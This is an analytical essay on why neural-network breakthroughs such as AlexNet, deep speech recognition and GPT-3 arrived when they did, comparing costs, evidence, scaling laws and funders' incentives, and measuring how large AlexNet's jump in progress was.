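People can act on a weak argument if acting is cheap. Suppose a funder in 2000 had valued a result like AlexNet's at $2 million. This figure is invented, and low given what followed. A year-long attempt would have needed about $1.5 million of desktop computers, $330,000 of labelled photographs and perhaps $50,000 for a graduate student. To justify spending about $1.88 million, the funder would have had to be 94% sure of success, and nobody could have been that sure.

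In 2007 the same attempt would have cost roughly $100,000, including labels, graphics cards and the student's pay, so the funder needed to give it only a 5% chance of success to justify the cost. By 2010 the labels were free and the cost was about $53,000, nearly all of it the student's pay, so a chance below 3% was enough. A team without rectified units would have needed more graphics cards, but in either year it would probably still have spent less on them than on the student.

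The evidence available in 2007 hardly justified putting neural networks' chance of success below 5%. By then they had read cheques for a decade, held the record on the standard set of digits, and improved in every published test that gave them more data. People's ability to recognise objects also shows that some large collection of neurons can learn to do it, though gwern is right that artificial networks were only a caricature of the brain. The failures on small photograph collections and the difficulty of training deep networks were reasons to think success unlikely, but both had known explanations that an experiment could test.

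Researchers could have settled some of the doubts even earlier with little effort. A sceptic with a spare desktop computer could have found out over a long weekend, before Cireşan's group did, that backpropagation can train a deep network on digits from random starting values. Simard and colleagues' 2003 paper already contained everything the method needed.

A funder can spread the risk over many attempts, but a student makes only one or two. A student who spent 2007 training a large neural network on photographs had a good chance of ending up with nothing to publish, and reviewers might have objected to the method even if the results were good. An SVM project would almost certainly have produced a paper. Choosing SVMs was therefore sensible for most individuals, and it remained so for several years after the field as a whole had too few people working on neural networks.

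The neglect was therefore mainly a failure of funders and senior researchers, who could have paid others to take the risk. The CIFAR programme did this for about $1 million a year, and its director supervised the team that built AlexNet. A second programme of the same size, started in 2007 and focused on photographs, could have labelled a million images in its first year and still paid for more than a dozen attempts.

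## What set off the move to deep learning

Speech engineers adopted deep neural networks before vision researchers did. Microsoft and Google had both put them into products by August 2012, nearly two months before the ImageNet contest closed, so AlexNet can't have started the whole movement. The two fields also switched on different evidence, which helps to show what ended the neglect.

### Speech recognition from 2009 to 2012

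The speech recognisers of the 2000s had two main parts. A hidden Markov model, the method that had won the speech contests of the late 1980s, kept track of the order of the sounds. A second statistical model, the Gaussian mixture model, scored how well each short slice of audio matched each possible speech sound. Around 1990 researchers had tried neural networks with one hidden layer for this scoring, but the gains were too small to displace a method that people had tuned for years.

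Hinton's group in Toronto tried again with deep networks on GPUs and presented its results at a workshop in 2009. The group tested its network on TIMIT, a small collection of recorded sentences in which a program has to identify each speech sound. Deng, Hinton and Kingsbury (2013) recall in *New Types of Deep Neural Network Learning for Speech Recognition* that the network did only slightly better than the best earlier system, which Deng had helped to build at Microsoft. But Microsoft's researchers found that the two systems made very different mistakes, which persuaded them to study neural networks further.

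The Toronto network used unsupervised pretraining, the method that had revived interest in deep networks in 2006. Pretraining turned out to matter less than people thought. *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that a six-layer network got 22.4% of TIMIT's sounds wrong with pretraining and 23.4% without it. Both error rates were lower than the 24.4% of the best older method published when the work began. Pretraining probably contributed more by making people willing to train deep networks at all.

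Students then carried the method into companies. George Dahl, from Toronto, interned at Microsoft's laboratory in Redmond and helped Dong Yu's team apply deep networks to spoken searches on mobile phones. According to Knies's *Deep-Neural-Network Speech Recognition Debuts*, Yu presented the work at Microsoft's Asian laboratory in October 2010. Frank Seide, a researcher there, was intrigued, and the two began working together on much larger collections of speech.

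They applied the recipe unchanged to Switchboard, a standard collection of telephone conversations. The existing system got 27.4% of the words wrong. A network with one hidden layer, given several neighbouring slices of sound at once, got 25.7% wrong. A network with seven hidden layers and the same number of parameters, about 45 million, got 19.6% wrong, and two refinements reduced that to 18.5%. The small gain from one hidden layer helps explain why attempts around 1990 changed so little. The deep network also matched an older system trained on more than six times as much speech.

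Hinton and colleagues collected results from three companies. The figures are the share of words each system got wrong or, for Bing, the share of whole sentences.

| Test | Company | Hours of training speech | Older method | Deep network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing voice search | Microsoft | 24 | 36.2% | 30.4% |
| Switchboard | Microsoft | 309 | 27.4% | 18.5% |
| English broadcast news | IBM | 50 | 18.8% | 17.5% |
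| Google Voice Input | Google | 5,870 | 16.0% | 12.3% |
| YouTube | Google | 1,400 | 52.3% | 47.6% |

The gains range from 7% fewer errors on broadcast news to about a third fewer on Switchboard. For Google Voice Input, the older system made more errors even though it was trained on much more speech.

Microsoft announced the Switchboard result in August 2011 in *Speech Recognition Leaps Forward* (Chang, 2011). In June 2012, about two and a half years after the Toronto workshop, the company released the first commercial speech product to use a deep network, a service for searching audio and video recordings. *Acoustic Modeling and Deep Learning* (Vanhoucke, 2013) traces Google's work to the summer of 2011, when Hinton's student Navdeep Jaitly was an intern there. About a year later, by August 2012, a neural network was recognising speech on Android phones.

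Engineers could make the change this quickly because they replaced one part of the recogniser and kept the rest. According to ETCentric's *Google Improves Voice Recognition with Neural Algorithms* (2013), Vanhoucke, who worked on the Android system, told a reporter that it was a surprise to do so much better "by just changing the model". But not every product changed at once. Google's voicemail transcription had used the older method since its launch in 2009, and Google announced a neural replacement only in 2015, according to Beaufays's *The neural networks behind Google Voice transcription* (2015).

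Why did it happen then? In *Speech Recognition and Deep Learning* (2012), Vanhoucke describes a "20-year dry-spell" after the first experiments of the late 1980s, and credits larger collections of speech, faster computers and a better understanding of how to train large networks. The first of these can't explain the early results, because both TIMIT and Switchboard date from around 1990. Computing power explains more. Switchboard's 309 hours contain about 111 million slices of a hundredth of a second, and training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each slice:

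111 million × 45 million × 6 ≈ 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per pass.

If the network needed ten passes, the total was about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, a little less than AlexNet's. An ordinary laboratory could first afford that much computation between 2007 and 2009, and the Toronto group had its first results in 2009. So some speech researchers started almost as soon as they could afford to.

### Cireşan's contest wins and the dispute over credit

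The first wins in vision went to DanNet, a GPU-trained network that Cireşan's group built in Schmidhuber's laboratory. It won contests on Chinese handwriting in May 2011, traffic signs in August 2011, images of brain tissue in March 2012 and images of breast-cancer tissue in September 2012. These dates are from Schmidhuber's *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* (2022); Hsu places all four wins in 2011.

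The traffic-sign result was the most impressive. DanNet misread 0.56% of the signs, about half the rate of the human volunteers. It made 68% fewer errors than its nearest rival, a convolutional network by Pierre Sermanet and LeCun, and about a sixth as many as the best program without a neural network. AlexNet's lead over its runner-up a year later was proportionally smaller, at 41% fewer errors.

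A wide margin in a public contest was therefore not enough to change the field. Hsu blames the small datasets, but the subject matter and the audience probably mattered too. The images were 48 by 48 pixels and showed traffic signs, which are designed to be easy to tell apart. Vision researchers who dismissed handwritten digits as a toy problem could dismiss signs for the same reason. The contest also took place at a conference on neural networks, where few people needed persuading. Schmidhuber says his group's paper on DanNet reached the main vision conference only in July 2012, less than three months before the ImageNet deadline. AlexNet followed so soon that nobody can know how many people the DanNet paper would have persuaded by itself.

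Schmidhuber argues that DanNet deserves much of the credit that usually goes to AlexNet. It came earlier, it won every contest it entered in 2011 and 2012, and AlexNet was a similar network trained in a similar way. He can also answer the complaint about small pictures, because the images in the two medical contests were 512 and 2,048 pixels across, while ImageNet's were 256. He is writing about his own laboratory and acknowledges the apparent conflict of interest, but the order of events supports him.

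His case is weaker on how similar the two tests were. In the medical contests, a program had to find one kind of structure, such as a dividing cell, in one kind of image. In ImageNet, it had to choose between a thousand kinds of object in photographs from the web. The Toronto team cited Cireşan's record error rate of below 0.3% on handwritten digits, then argued that real objects vary so much that a program needs far more examples to recognise them. The team also used dropout, which no 2011 network did.

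Schmidhuber himself wrote in 2014 that GPU-trained networks of this type were "not a breakthrough in the scientific sense", given the earlier work on convolution, pooling and GPUs. He called them a breakthrough in efficient coding, which is a fair description of both programs. Cireşan's group was the first to show that such networks could win vision contests, and Krizhevsky's was the first to do so on a task that most vision researchers cared about.

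### The 2012 ImageNet contest

Six teams entered the classification part of the 2012 contest. The official results (ImageNet 2012) include two versions of AlexNet, and the figure for a single network comes from the Toronto paper.

| Entry | Top-5 error |
|---|---|
| AlexNet, seven networks, two with extra training photographs | 15.3% |
| AlexNet, five networks | 16.4% |
| AlexNet, one network | 18.2% |
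| University of Tokyo | 26.2% |
| University of Oxford | 27.0% |
| Xerox and INRIA, a French research institute | 27.1% |
| University of Amsterdam | 29.6% |
| Second team from Xerox and INRIA | 34.5% |

The 16.4% result is the fairest to compare with the runner-up's, since the Tokyo team also used only the contest's photographs. The single network's score is on the validation images, whose labels the teams had, but the Toronto team reported that scores on the validation images and the hidden test images were nearly the same.

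The rivals' scores made the result especially persuasive. All five teams started from hand-designed features and combined them in much the same way. Strong groups in several countries had refined this approach, and the best three teams finished within one percentage point of one another. The program that started from raw pixels was about ten points ahead of them.

Neither luck nor tuning to the test set could explain the gap of almost ten points on ImageNet. With 100,000 test photographs, chance could shift a score by only a few tenths of a point. The organisers released the photographs without labels, and teams learned their scores only after the contest ended, so they couldn't use the scores to adjust their entries. In the qualifying round of the traffic-sign contest, teams could resubmit repeatedly, and Schmidhuber describes how their scores improved as they learned about the test set,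 until the organisers set a limit of ten resubmissions. The top two teams in that round finished with error rates of 1.02% and 1.03%.

An analysis by ImageNet (2013) found that AlexNet beat the Tokyo program in nearly every category. The Toronto team also won the contest's second task, naming the object and drawing a box around it. Their error was 34.2% without extra photographs, compared with 50.0% for Oxford, although Russakovsky and colleagues judge Toronto's method for placing the boxes to be the weaker one.

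Finally, the people running the contest had no stake in neural networks. Understanding AI quotes Li recalling that most people in the field saw them as "a dusty artifact encased in glass". Li had planned to skip the workshop in Florence where the winners would present their work, but flew there from California when the result came in.

Krizhevsky presented the result to a packed room in October. LeCun stood up afterwards and called it proof, and a turning point for computer vision. But LeCun already believed in neural networks, and according to Hsu the veteran vision researchers were not convinced. They could check the result themselves, because the photographs were free to researchers and Krizhevsky had published his GPU code. The Toronto team's slides also showed how little hardware the training had needed.

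### What researchers and companies did next

The contest attracted 21 teams in its first three years combined. In 2013 it attracted 24, and Russakovsky and colleagues report that the vast majority of entries used deep convolutional networks. In 2014, 36 teams entered, and almost all of them used such networks.

The newcomers got good results with the method. Of the 18 teams that entered the classification task in 2013, nine beat AlexNet's 16.4% error rate, and sixteen beat the second-place score from 2012. Two teams that lost in 2012, Amsterdam and Oxford, had also added convolutional networks. Amsterdam's error rate fell from 29.6% to 14.3%, and Oxford's from 27.0% to 15.2%.

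Some of the best results came from people with few resources. Clarifai, a new company whose entry lists only Matthew Zeiler, won with 11.7%. Andrew Howard, a consultant who also entered alone, reached 13.6%. One person could therefore improve on the proof within a year, which suggests that neither money nor staff had been the main obstacle.

Researchers changed more slowly where they had less direct evidence. The 2013 contest added a harder task, finding every object in a picture that belonged to one of 200 categories. A team from Amsterdam won that task with a system that still relied mainly on hand-designed features and used a convolutional network to adjust the scores. A year later nearly every team built its system around convolutional networks, and the best score almost doubled.

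Free software made the change easier. Yangqing Jia, whose Berkeley team entered in 2013, released Caffe, a program for building and training convolutional networks. At least three of the 2014 teams cite it. They could start from working code, whereas Krizhevsky had to write his own.

Companies moved even faster than researchers. The Chinese search company Baidu offered Hinton $12 million for his work. On a lawyer's advice, Hinton instead set up a company with Krizhevsky and Sutskever. He auctioned it by email from a hotel room at Lake Tahoe in December 2012. Metz (2021) describes the auction in *The Secret Auction That Set Off the Race for AI Supremacy*. The bidders were Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind, a London start-up then two years old. Google won with a bid of $44 million for a company with three people and no product, and completed the purchase in March 2013. The price was more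 than four times what CIFAR had given Hinton's whole research programme over ten years.

Google also offered computing power. Peter Norvig, who had given up on neural networks as a student, told MIT Technology Review that the company had asked Hinton whether he would like to run models "100 times bigger than anyone else's". In December 2013 Facebook announced that LeCun would lead its new AI laboratory (Marginally Interesting, 2014). Google then bought DeepMind for £400 million, and Andrew Ng went to lead research at Baidu, according to The Conversation's *AI cheating scandal makes machine learning sound like a sport*.

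AlexNet explains only part of this spending. Google and Microsoft had been using deep networks for speech since the summer of 2012, and Google had already trained a very large one on unlabelled images. When they bid for Hinton's company, they had seen deep networks succeed on two quite different problems. *Recent Advances in Deep Learning for Speech Research at Microsoft* (Deng, Li et al., 2013) already described deep learning as becoming a mainstream technology for speech recognition at industrial scale.

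### A new input, a lower price or visible evidence

By the end of 2009 an ordinary laboratory could get both the graphics cards and the photographs that AlexNet needed. In 2011 Sutskever persuaded Krizhevsky to try ImageNet, and the work took about another year. So these inputs lay unused for more than a year before this attempt began, and nearly three years passed before it produced a result. Most entrants in the ImageNet competition then switched to deep learning within about a year.

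The comparison exaggerates the effect of the proof, because following a published method is easier than finding one. The Toronto group had to work out dropout and settings that took a year to find, while the 2013 entrants could read about them. But a published method alone had not been enough before. Cireşan's group described its program in 2011, and nobody entered a deep network in that year's ImageNet contest. In speech, Toronto's method was public from 2009, and it spread first to laboratories where someone had worked with Hinton's students or studied their results closely.

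A lower price doesn't explain the timing of the wider switch either. In 2009 Hinton told about a thousand machine learning researchers to buy Nvidia cards. Downloads of CUDA, the software needed to program them, peaked that year and then fell for three years, even as the cards became faster for the money. Some vision researchers already had suitable cards but used them for other methods. Amsterdam's entry in the 2011 contest, for example, included an SVM trained on a GPU.

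Cheap chips and labelled photographs did set off the work of the few people who produced the proof, who already expected neural networks to succeed. The Toronto group took up GPUs within about two years of CUDA's release. Sutskever already believed that neural networks would keep improving with more data, and ImageNet gave him a way to test this. Most other vision researchers switched when they saw evidence on a task they respected. They had been able to use the same photographs since 2009, but until October 2012 they had little reason to think they should train a neural network on them.

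## How the delay in scaling language models compares

Ilya Sutskever, who persuaded Krizhevsky to try ImageNet, also had a part in GPT-3, a later program that writes text and that people often compare with AlexNet. OpenAI presented it in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which credits Sutskever as an early advocate of making such models larger. Google researchers had published GPT-3's basic design three years earlier, and OpenAI's main change was to make the model larger. Could somebody have made a model that large sooner?

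### From the transformer to ChatGPT

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Nobody has to label the training data, because the text itself contains the correct next token.

Before 2017 a common choice for language models was the LSTM, a network that reads one token at a time and keeps a running summary of what it has read. It can't start on a token until it has finished the previous one, which wastes a GPU's ability to do many calculations at once. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) replaced the LSTM with the transformer. For each token, a transformer scores how relevant the other tokens are and averages their signals, weighted by those scores. In training it does this for every token in a text at once. The paper's larger model set a record for translating English into German after training for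 three and a half days on eight GPUs.

OpenAI then trained transformers on general text from the web. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 40 gigabytes of text, while GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 570 gigabytes, according to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021). ChatGPT, which offered a successor of GPT-3 through a free chat page, brought the technology to the general public.

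| System | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Cost of the final training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer for translation | June 2017 | 2 × 10¹⁹ | $1,000 |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | about 2 × 10²¹ | $40,000 to $90,000 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3 × 10²³ | $5 million to $12 million |
| ChatGPT | November 2022 | probably between GPT-3 and GPT-4 | not published |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ | $40 million |

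Several of these figures are rough. For GPT-3, Brown's team counted six operations per parameter for each token:

6 × 174.6 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP.

OpenAI gave no figure for the computation used to train GPT-2, but a model of similar size in the GPT-3 paper took 2.4 × 10²¹ operations. In the 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, gwern put the cost of GPT-3's training run at about $5 million. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* gives $12 million, with a likely range of $5 million to $33 million, and $49 million when failed runs and preliminary experiments are included. The table's cost for GPT-2 assumes the same price per operation as for GPT-3, and its cost for the 2017 transformer assumes a graphics card rented for $1.50 an hour.

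The figure for GPT-4's training cost comes from *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), which counts electricity and the value the hardware lost during the run. Buying that hardware would have cost about $800 million. By the same accounting, Krizhevsky's two cards lost about $3 in value during AlexNet's final run.

### Scaling laws as advance evidence

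A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts. It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2.3 corresponds to a typical p of 10%, and a loss of 1.73 to about 18%.

In January 2020 Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, reported that the loss falls along a smooth curve as models grow. They had trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. For a model of the best size for its budget, they found

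L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.05

where L is the loss and C is the training compute in units of 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Ten times the compute lowers the loss by 11%. GPT-3 took about 3,640 of these units, so the formula predicts a loss of 1.76. The curve that OpenAI later fitted to the GPT-3 models gives 1.73. The two curves come from different collections of text, so the close match is partly luck. Still, a formula based on models less than a hundredth the size of GPT-3 had come very close.

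GPT-3 cut GPT-2's loss by about a quarter, from about 2.3 to 1.73, when both are measured using natural logarithms. Gwern writes that GPT-3 halved the loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but the 3.3 is in bits.

A curve like this makes an expensive run less risky. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) describes scaling laws as a way to "de-risk investments in large models". Drawing the curve also takes fairly little computation. The four smallest models in the GPT-3 family together took 1.5% as much computation as the largest. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with up to 10,000 times less computation.

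But the curve predicts the loss, not what a model will be able to do. GPT-2 correctly answered 4% of the questions in a test called Natural Questions, and GPT-3 correctly answered 30% after seeing some examples. Gwern knew of nobody who had made a numerical prediction of when such abilities would appear.

Researchers before AlexNet had less evidence about scaling, but they did have some. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) reviews theory from the early 1990s that predicted smooth improvement with more data. It also cites Banko and Brill, who in 2001 measured such a curve on a language task with up to a billion words. Hestness's team at Baidu used about 50 years of GPU time to measure curves for translation, language modelling, images and speech. The old theory predicted the shape of these curves correctly but overestimated the improvement.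 In its usual forms, it predicted that ten times the data would cut errors by at least 68%, but the measured reductions were between 15% and 55%.

From December 2017, then, language researchers had published curves for their own subject, which vision researchers before AlexNet never had for photographs.

### How much came from scale and how much from methods

Recent estimates suggest that the crucial method behind GPT-3's abilities was the transformer, published in 2017. If those abilities had depended on methods invented in 2019, a team in 2017 could not have achieved them, however much it spent.

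*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) starts from an earlier estimate that better methods allowed a 2023 language model to match one built with 2012 methods using 22,000 times less computation. The computation used in training grew about ten million times over roughly the same period.

To see where the factor of 22,000 came from, Gundlach's team removed improvements from a small transformer one at a time. Most had raised efficiency by less than a factor of two. Together, all the changes they tested, including the switch from LSTM to transformer, raised it by a factor of about 8. But the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with the amount of computation. The transformer was 29 times as efficient at a lower loss and, by extrapolation, about 77 times as efficient at the computing levels of 2017. The gains from later refinements did not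 grow with computation.

These results come from networks with fewer than 30 million parameters, so applying them to models thousands of times larger is a long extrapolation. They also conflict with Hestness's finding that a better design lowers the error but leaves the slope of the curve unchanged, although Hestness's team tested older designs. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a small trial of the transformer, like one of rectified linear units, would have shown only a fraction of its value.

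*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that progress in methods has mainly benefited large training runs. It also considers an extreme case in which better methods add nothing until there is enough computing power to use them.

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson compared 809 language models released between 2022 and 2025 on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Methods that spread across the field made models 7.5 times more efficient, while the computation used to train the best model grew about 5,000-fold. They attributed 80% to 90% of the best models' performance to computation. Methods mattered much more for small models. Among the major developers, the computation needed to reach a fixed, modest score fell 50-fold, close to the 44-fold saving that Hernandez and Brown found for matching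 AlexNet.

By Gundlach's measurements, the refinements made after 2017 improved computing efficiency by less than a factor of ten. A team with the 2017 transformer and GPT-3's computing budget would therefore probably have got much of GPT-3's performance. A vision team in 2007, without dropout and rectified units, was in a similar position.

### The two delays side by side

| | AlexNet (2012) | GPT-3 (2020) |
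|---|---|---|
| Main method published | 1989, with important additions up to July 2012 | June 2017 |
| Enough computing power | 2007 to 2009, in ordinary shops | 2017, at a few companies |
| Enough data | 2009 | on the web throughout |
| Price of the decisive run | $600 to buy two cards | $5 million to $12 million |
| Price with trials | about $53,000, mostly a student's pay | about $49 million for computation |
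| Who could afford it | almost any laboratory | a few large or well-funded companies |
| Opinion beforehand | most vision researchers had rejected neural networks | neural networks dominant, opinion divided on size |
| Sceptics' evidence | poor results on small photograph collections | GPT-2's weak scores and rising costs |
| How quickly others followed | most contest entrants within about a year | first better model after 7 months, first deliberate copy after 23 |

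GPT-3 passes the existence test from about 2017 or 2018. In 2017, the year the transformer appeared, DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. OpenAI estimated, in a figure gwern quotes, that this took about half as much computation as GPT-3, so at least one company could already manage runs of nearly that size. The text was already on the web, and Rethink Priorities puts the cost of gathering GPT-3's training data at about $660,000.

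The software was less ready. GPT-3's parameters take up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, while the largest V100, the type of graphics card OpenAI used, had 32 gigabytes of memory, so the model had to be split across many cards. GPT-3's core team of 25 people included specialists in doing this. A team in 2017 would have had to write most of the code for it themselves, as would a vision team with nine graphics cards in 2007.

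The result of the price test depends on the team. Cottier and colleagues assume that the amount of computation a dollar could buy grew by about 38% a year. At that rate, GPT-3's $49 million of computation would have cost about $120 million in mid-2017. Google, which had already paid £400 million for DeepMind, could have afforded that, but a university laboratory could not. Rethink Priorities estimated that even in 2022, a team with $2 million for computation could have copied GPT-3 only if it had the staff and hardware of the top three to seven laboratories.

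GPT-2's final training run cost under $100,000, which many companies and some universities could have afforded. By 2017, Google's translation researchers had already used about 10²¹ FLOP on one set of models, about half of what GPT-2 probably took. The claim that progress after 2017 required millions of dollars is therefore true of GPT-3 but not of GPT-2.

Foresight was worth much more to a language team than to a vision team because the language project cost much more. A 5% chance of success would have justified a vision project in 2007, but it justifies a $49 million project only if success is worth about $1 billion. If a scaling curve raises the chance to 50%, success has to be worth only $98 million. A company deciding whether to train GPT-3 therefore had good reason to want the curve first, while a vision team could have gone ahead without one.

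OpenAI acted quickly on its scaling research, publishing the GPT-3 paper four months after the scaling paper. Kaplan and McCandlish worked on both projects, and the GPT-3 paper credits them with predicting that a giant model would show continued gains. Rethink Priorities estimates that OpenAI could have published the GPT-3 paper about four months sooner.

GPT-3 met the definition of an idle gain for perhaps two years, but only for the few companies that could afford to build it. AlexNet's result was idle for about three years, and nearly any laboratory could have tried to achieve it.

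### The doubters and the followers

Neural networks were certainly popular after 2017. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* treats the very large training runs of the time as a separate era, which Cottier and colleagues date from October 2015. Researchers also favored larger models, up to a point. The largest transformer language models grew from about 100 million parameters in 2018 to 1.5 billion with GPT-2. Nvidia, Google and Microsoft then trained models with 8, 11 and 17 billion parameters within about a year. Google's model used a tenth as much computation as GPT-3. Vision researchers had not increased the size of their models in this way before AlexNet.

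People who doubted that the next increase in scale would be worthwhile had real evidence. GPT-2 was poor at answering questions, and even GPT-3 scored only 34% on one test of whether a statement follows from another, where guessing gives 33%. Gwern, who had called scaling the theme of the year in *2019 News*, still suspected before GPT-3 that the benefits of size were starting to run out. Gwern later recalled in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that most people found the GPT-3 paper disappointing.

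Some people still doubted scaling after GPT-3. A blog post, *larger language models may disappoint you*, predicted that future models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-2 was not. Later models have proved this wrong. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argued that the growth in computation could not last, because training was expensive, chips were scarce and large groups of processors were hard to coordinate. It was right about the pace. OpenAI estimated that the computation used to train notable models grew about elevenfold a year from 2012 to 2018, while a later estimate for a longer period is about fourfold a year. CSET also expected researchers to turn away from computation as their main strategy, but the leading companies did the opposite.

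Rethink Priorities studied how other organisations caught up with GPT-3. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, by December 2020 but did not publish the results for about a year. Meta published OPT-175B, a deliberate copy of GPT-3, in May 2022. Its final training run cost about $1.7 million, roughly a seventh of the estimated cost for GPT-3, partly because newer chips were more efficient. Waiting therefore saved Meta far more than the few hundred dollars a vision team would have saved by waiting a year after AlexNet.

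The study concludes that computing power was the main obstacle for most organisations, followed by skilled staff. DeepMind and Google had both but, according to the study, had not realised how useful large language models were or how predictably they improved with size. The study estimates that if OpenAI had published nothing, somebody else would have discovered either GPT-3's abilities or the scaling laws about six months later, with a range of one to 18 months.

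### GPT-4 on the graphics cards of 2012

Someone with unlimited money could have bought enough computing power to train a large language model much earlier than 2017. Epoch AI simulated the largest training run possible in 2012 on the GTX 580, the type of card used to train AlexNet. It found that a run could have reached 10²⁶ FLOP in three months, about the scale of GPT-4, with 16 million cards at a cost of about $5 billion.

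The hard part is getting so many cards to work together. In the simulation, 1,024 copies of the model each read different text. Each copy consists of 32 groups of cards, and each group holds a different set of layers. Within a group, 512 cards share every matrix multiplication:

1,024 × 32 × 512 ≈ 16.8 million cards.

The cards have to exchange results constantly, and some steps must wait for others. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024), which describes the theory behind the simulator, gives a minimum time for a forward and backward pass through the model. The pass requires at least four matrix multiplications per block of layers, all done one after another. With 100 blocks and a delay of 22.5 microseconds per multiplication, it takes at least 9 milliseconds, however many cards share the work.

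Epoch AI marks that delay as speculative, along with the delays between cards and the assumption that a card can reach 85% of its peak speed. To perform 10²⁶ FLOP in three months, the 16.8 million cards would have to average about half their peak speed. Krizhevsky's two cards averaged about a third of theirs. At that rate, the run would need about 25 million cards, which would cost over $7 billion.

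The $5 billion also covers only the cards, not the computers to hold them, the network, the buildings or the power supply. Each card drew up to 244 watts, so together they would have needed about 4 gigawatts, the output of several large power stations. Nvidia's total revenue at the time was about $4 billion a year.

The Decoder's *GPT-4 could have been trained on 2012 GPUs* estimates that doing so would have cost about ten times as much as using modern hardware. That fits Epoch AI's figure of about $400 million for the GPUs in GPT-4's cluster, but only if training took 10²⁶ FLOP, the top of The Decoder's range of 10²⁵ to 10²⁶. At the bottom of the range, 1.6 million 2012 GPUs would have been enough, at a cost of about $500 million.

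A team in 2012 would also have lacked the transformer. The simulation assumes that cards can work on many tokens of a text at once, which an LSTM can't do. Even if the team had got around this, its methods would have wasted most of the computation. Gundlach and colleagues can account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency over the LSTM by 2023, and the older estimate is 22,000-fold. Dividing 10²⁶ by those numbers gives 3 × 10²² and 5 × 10²¹. For $5 billion, the team might have got a model between GPT-2 and a tenth of GPT-3 in scale. The result could have been worse, since the LSTM falls further behind the transformer as computation grows.

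Nobody in 2012 had collected and cleaned anywhere near enough text for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, either. A later rule of thumb is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. For that much compute, this means a model with about 900 billion parameters and 18 trillion tokens of text, 60 times as many tokens as GPT-3 was trained on.

No one had a reason to spend the money either. Even after AlexNet's win, Google paid only $44 million for Hinton's company. Language researchers had no scaling curve for large networks, so a $5 billion order would have been based on a guess. The simulation gives an upper limit on what the chips could have done. The run was not a missed opportunity, because it fails the tests of price and foresight, and without the transformer it also fails the existence test.

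### One pattern or two

Gwern argues that in both delays the hardware was ready but hardly anyone believed in using it. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern writes that Google Brain, Google's main AI laboratory, was too focused on products to try something like GPT-3. DeepMind expected to build intelligence piece by piece, with a new algorithm for each piece, so it had little reason to bet on one simple network. OpenAI had less money than either but was more willing to make that bet. Sutskever has given a similar explanation of the earlier delay. He said that the ideas were already there, and that once the data and computing power came, the missing piece was "conviction".

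Rethink Priorities' findings support this for Google and DeepMind, which lacked only the belief that scaling would work. The technical evidence also fits. In both cases, an important method showed its full value only in large networks, so people who judged it by small trials underestimated it.

One reason to see two different patterns is the difference in price. An attempt at AlexNet was cheap, so money can't explain why so few people tried. An attempt at GPT-3 cost tens of millions of dollars, so a manager could think it fairly likely to succeed and still refuse to fund it. Gwern's evidence of disbelief comes partly from researchers' scorn on Twitter, which is a poor guide to companies' plans. Nvidia, Google and Microsoft were all training larger language models at the time.

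Cost also more easily explains why no company started the projects a hundred times larger that some observers expected within months of GPT-3. At GPT-3's price per operation, such a run would have cost between $500 million and $1.2 billion, and its backers could predict the model's loss but not what customers would pay for. Gwern instead took the absence of such projects as a sign that companies still didn't believe in scaling.

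Disbelief explains less of the delay in scaling language models than of the earlier neglect of neural networks. Thousands of laboratories could have attempted something like AlexNet in 2010, and only widespread disbelief in neural networks explains why almost none did. Only a handful of companies could have attempted GPT-3 in 2018, and ordinary caution about the cost explains most of their delay. Disbelief in scaling probably added some months at Google and DeepMind, which could easily have paid.

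## What the episode says about sudden or gradual AI progress

AlexNet lowered the best error rate in the ImageNet contest by 9.4 percentage points in one year, compared with a drop of 2.4 points the year before. Forecasters want to know whether advances in AI usually come in jumps like this. Gradual progress would let people study somewhat weaker systems before the most powerful ones exist, while sudden progress might give them very little warning.

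### How many years of progress came at once

One way to measure a jump is in years, as in AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a survey by a group that researches the future of AI. Suppose a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by 2 units a year. Five years later somebody raises it to 800. At the old pace those 200 units would have taken 100 years, and only five years have passed, so the jump is worth 95 years:

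jump = (new improvement ÷ earlier improvement per year) − years since the last record.

By this measure AlexNet was worth 3, 4 or 6 years, depending on the scale used, according to AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*. On the raw error rate, going from 50% to 49% counts as much as going from 2% to 1%, although the second step halves the number of mistakes and is surely harder. The logarithm of the error rate counts every halving equally. The reciprocal is the number of images a program labels per mistake, so it gives the most weight to improvements at low error rates.

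The contest winners' scores are enough to check the sums:

| Scale | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | Years of earlier progress | Jump, less the year that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-5 error | 28.2% | 25.8% | 16.4% | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Natural logarithm of the error | 3.339 | 3.250 | 2.797 | 5.1 | 4.1 |
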